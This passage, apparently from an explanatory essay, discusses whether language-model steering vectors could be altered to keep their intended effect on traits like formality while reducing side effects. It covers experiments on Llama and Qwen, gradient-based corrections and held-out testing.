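This proof doesn't help anyone looking for a vector with fewer side effects, because two vectors that produce the same logits on every prompt also produce the same side effects. We need a pair of vectors that have the same effect on the intended behaviour but different effects on everything else.

The paper's experiments offer some evidence that such pairs exist. The researchers built vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, in a Llama and a Qwen model, then added random directions perpendicular to them. Trait scores under the original and altered vectors differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that the altered vectors kept 95% to 100% of the original effect in the same kind of experiment.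 But adding a perpendicular direction as long as the steering vector changed the model's output logits by 54% to 105% as much as steering itself had.

The trait test added vectors of length one, which may have been much shorter than those in the logit test, so the two results may not apply to the same vectors. The trait scores may also have been insensitive. Two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 gave similar scores, although vectors that point in largely opposite directions should normally affect sentiment differently if either has much effect.

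The linear condition gives a firmer reason to expect that different steering vectors could have the same intended effect. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, fixing the size of that effect leaves 4,095 dimensions in which the vector can vary. Choosing a vector at random is unlikely to help, since it would add new side effects about as often as it removed old ones. Ong and colleagues' estimated gradients, Wᵀrⱼ, could provide a better starting point. One could remove the steering vector's overlap with the gradients of the behaviours most at risk, then increase the strength to restore the intended effect. Because the forecasts often get the sign wrong, some of these corrections would worsen the side effects, so the new vector would need a full set of measurements.

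It would be sensible to build several such candidates, match them on the intended effect and compare them on a long list of behaviours. The best candidate should then be tested on prompts and behaviours that were not used to select it, to avoid the winner's curse.
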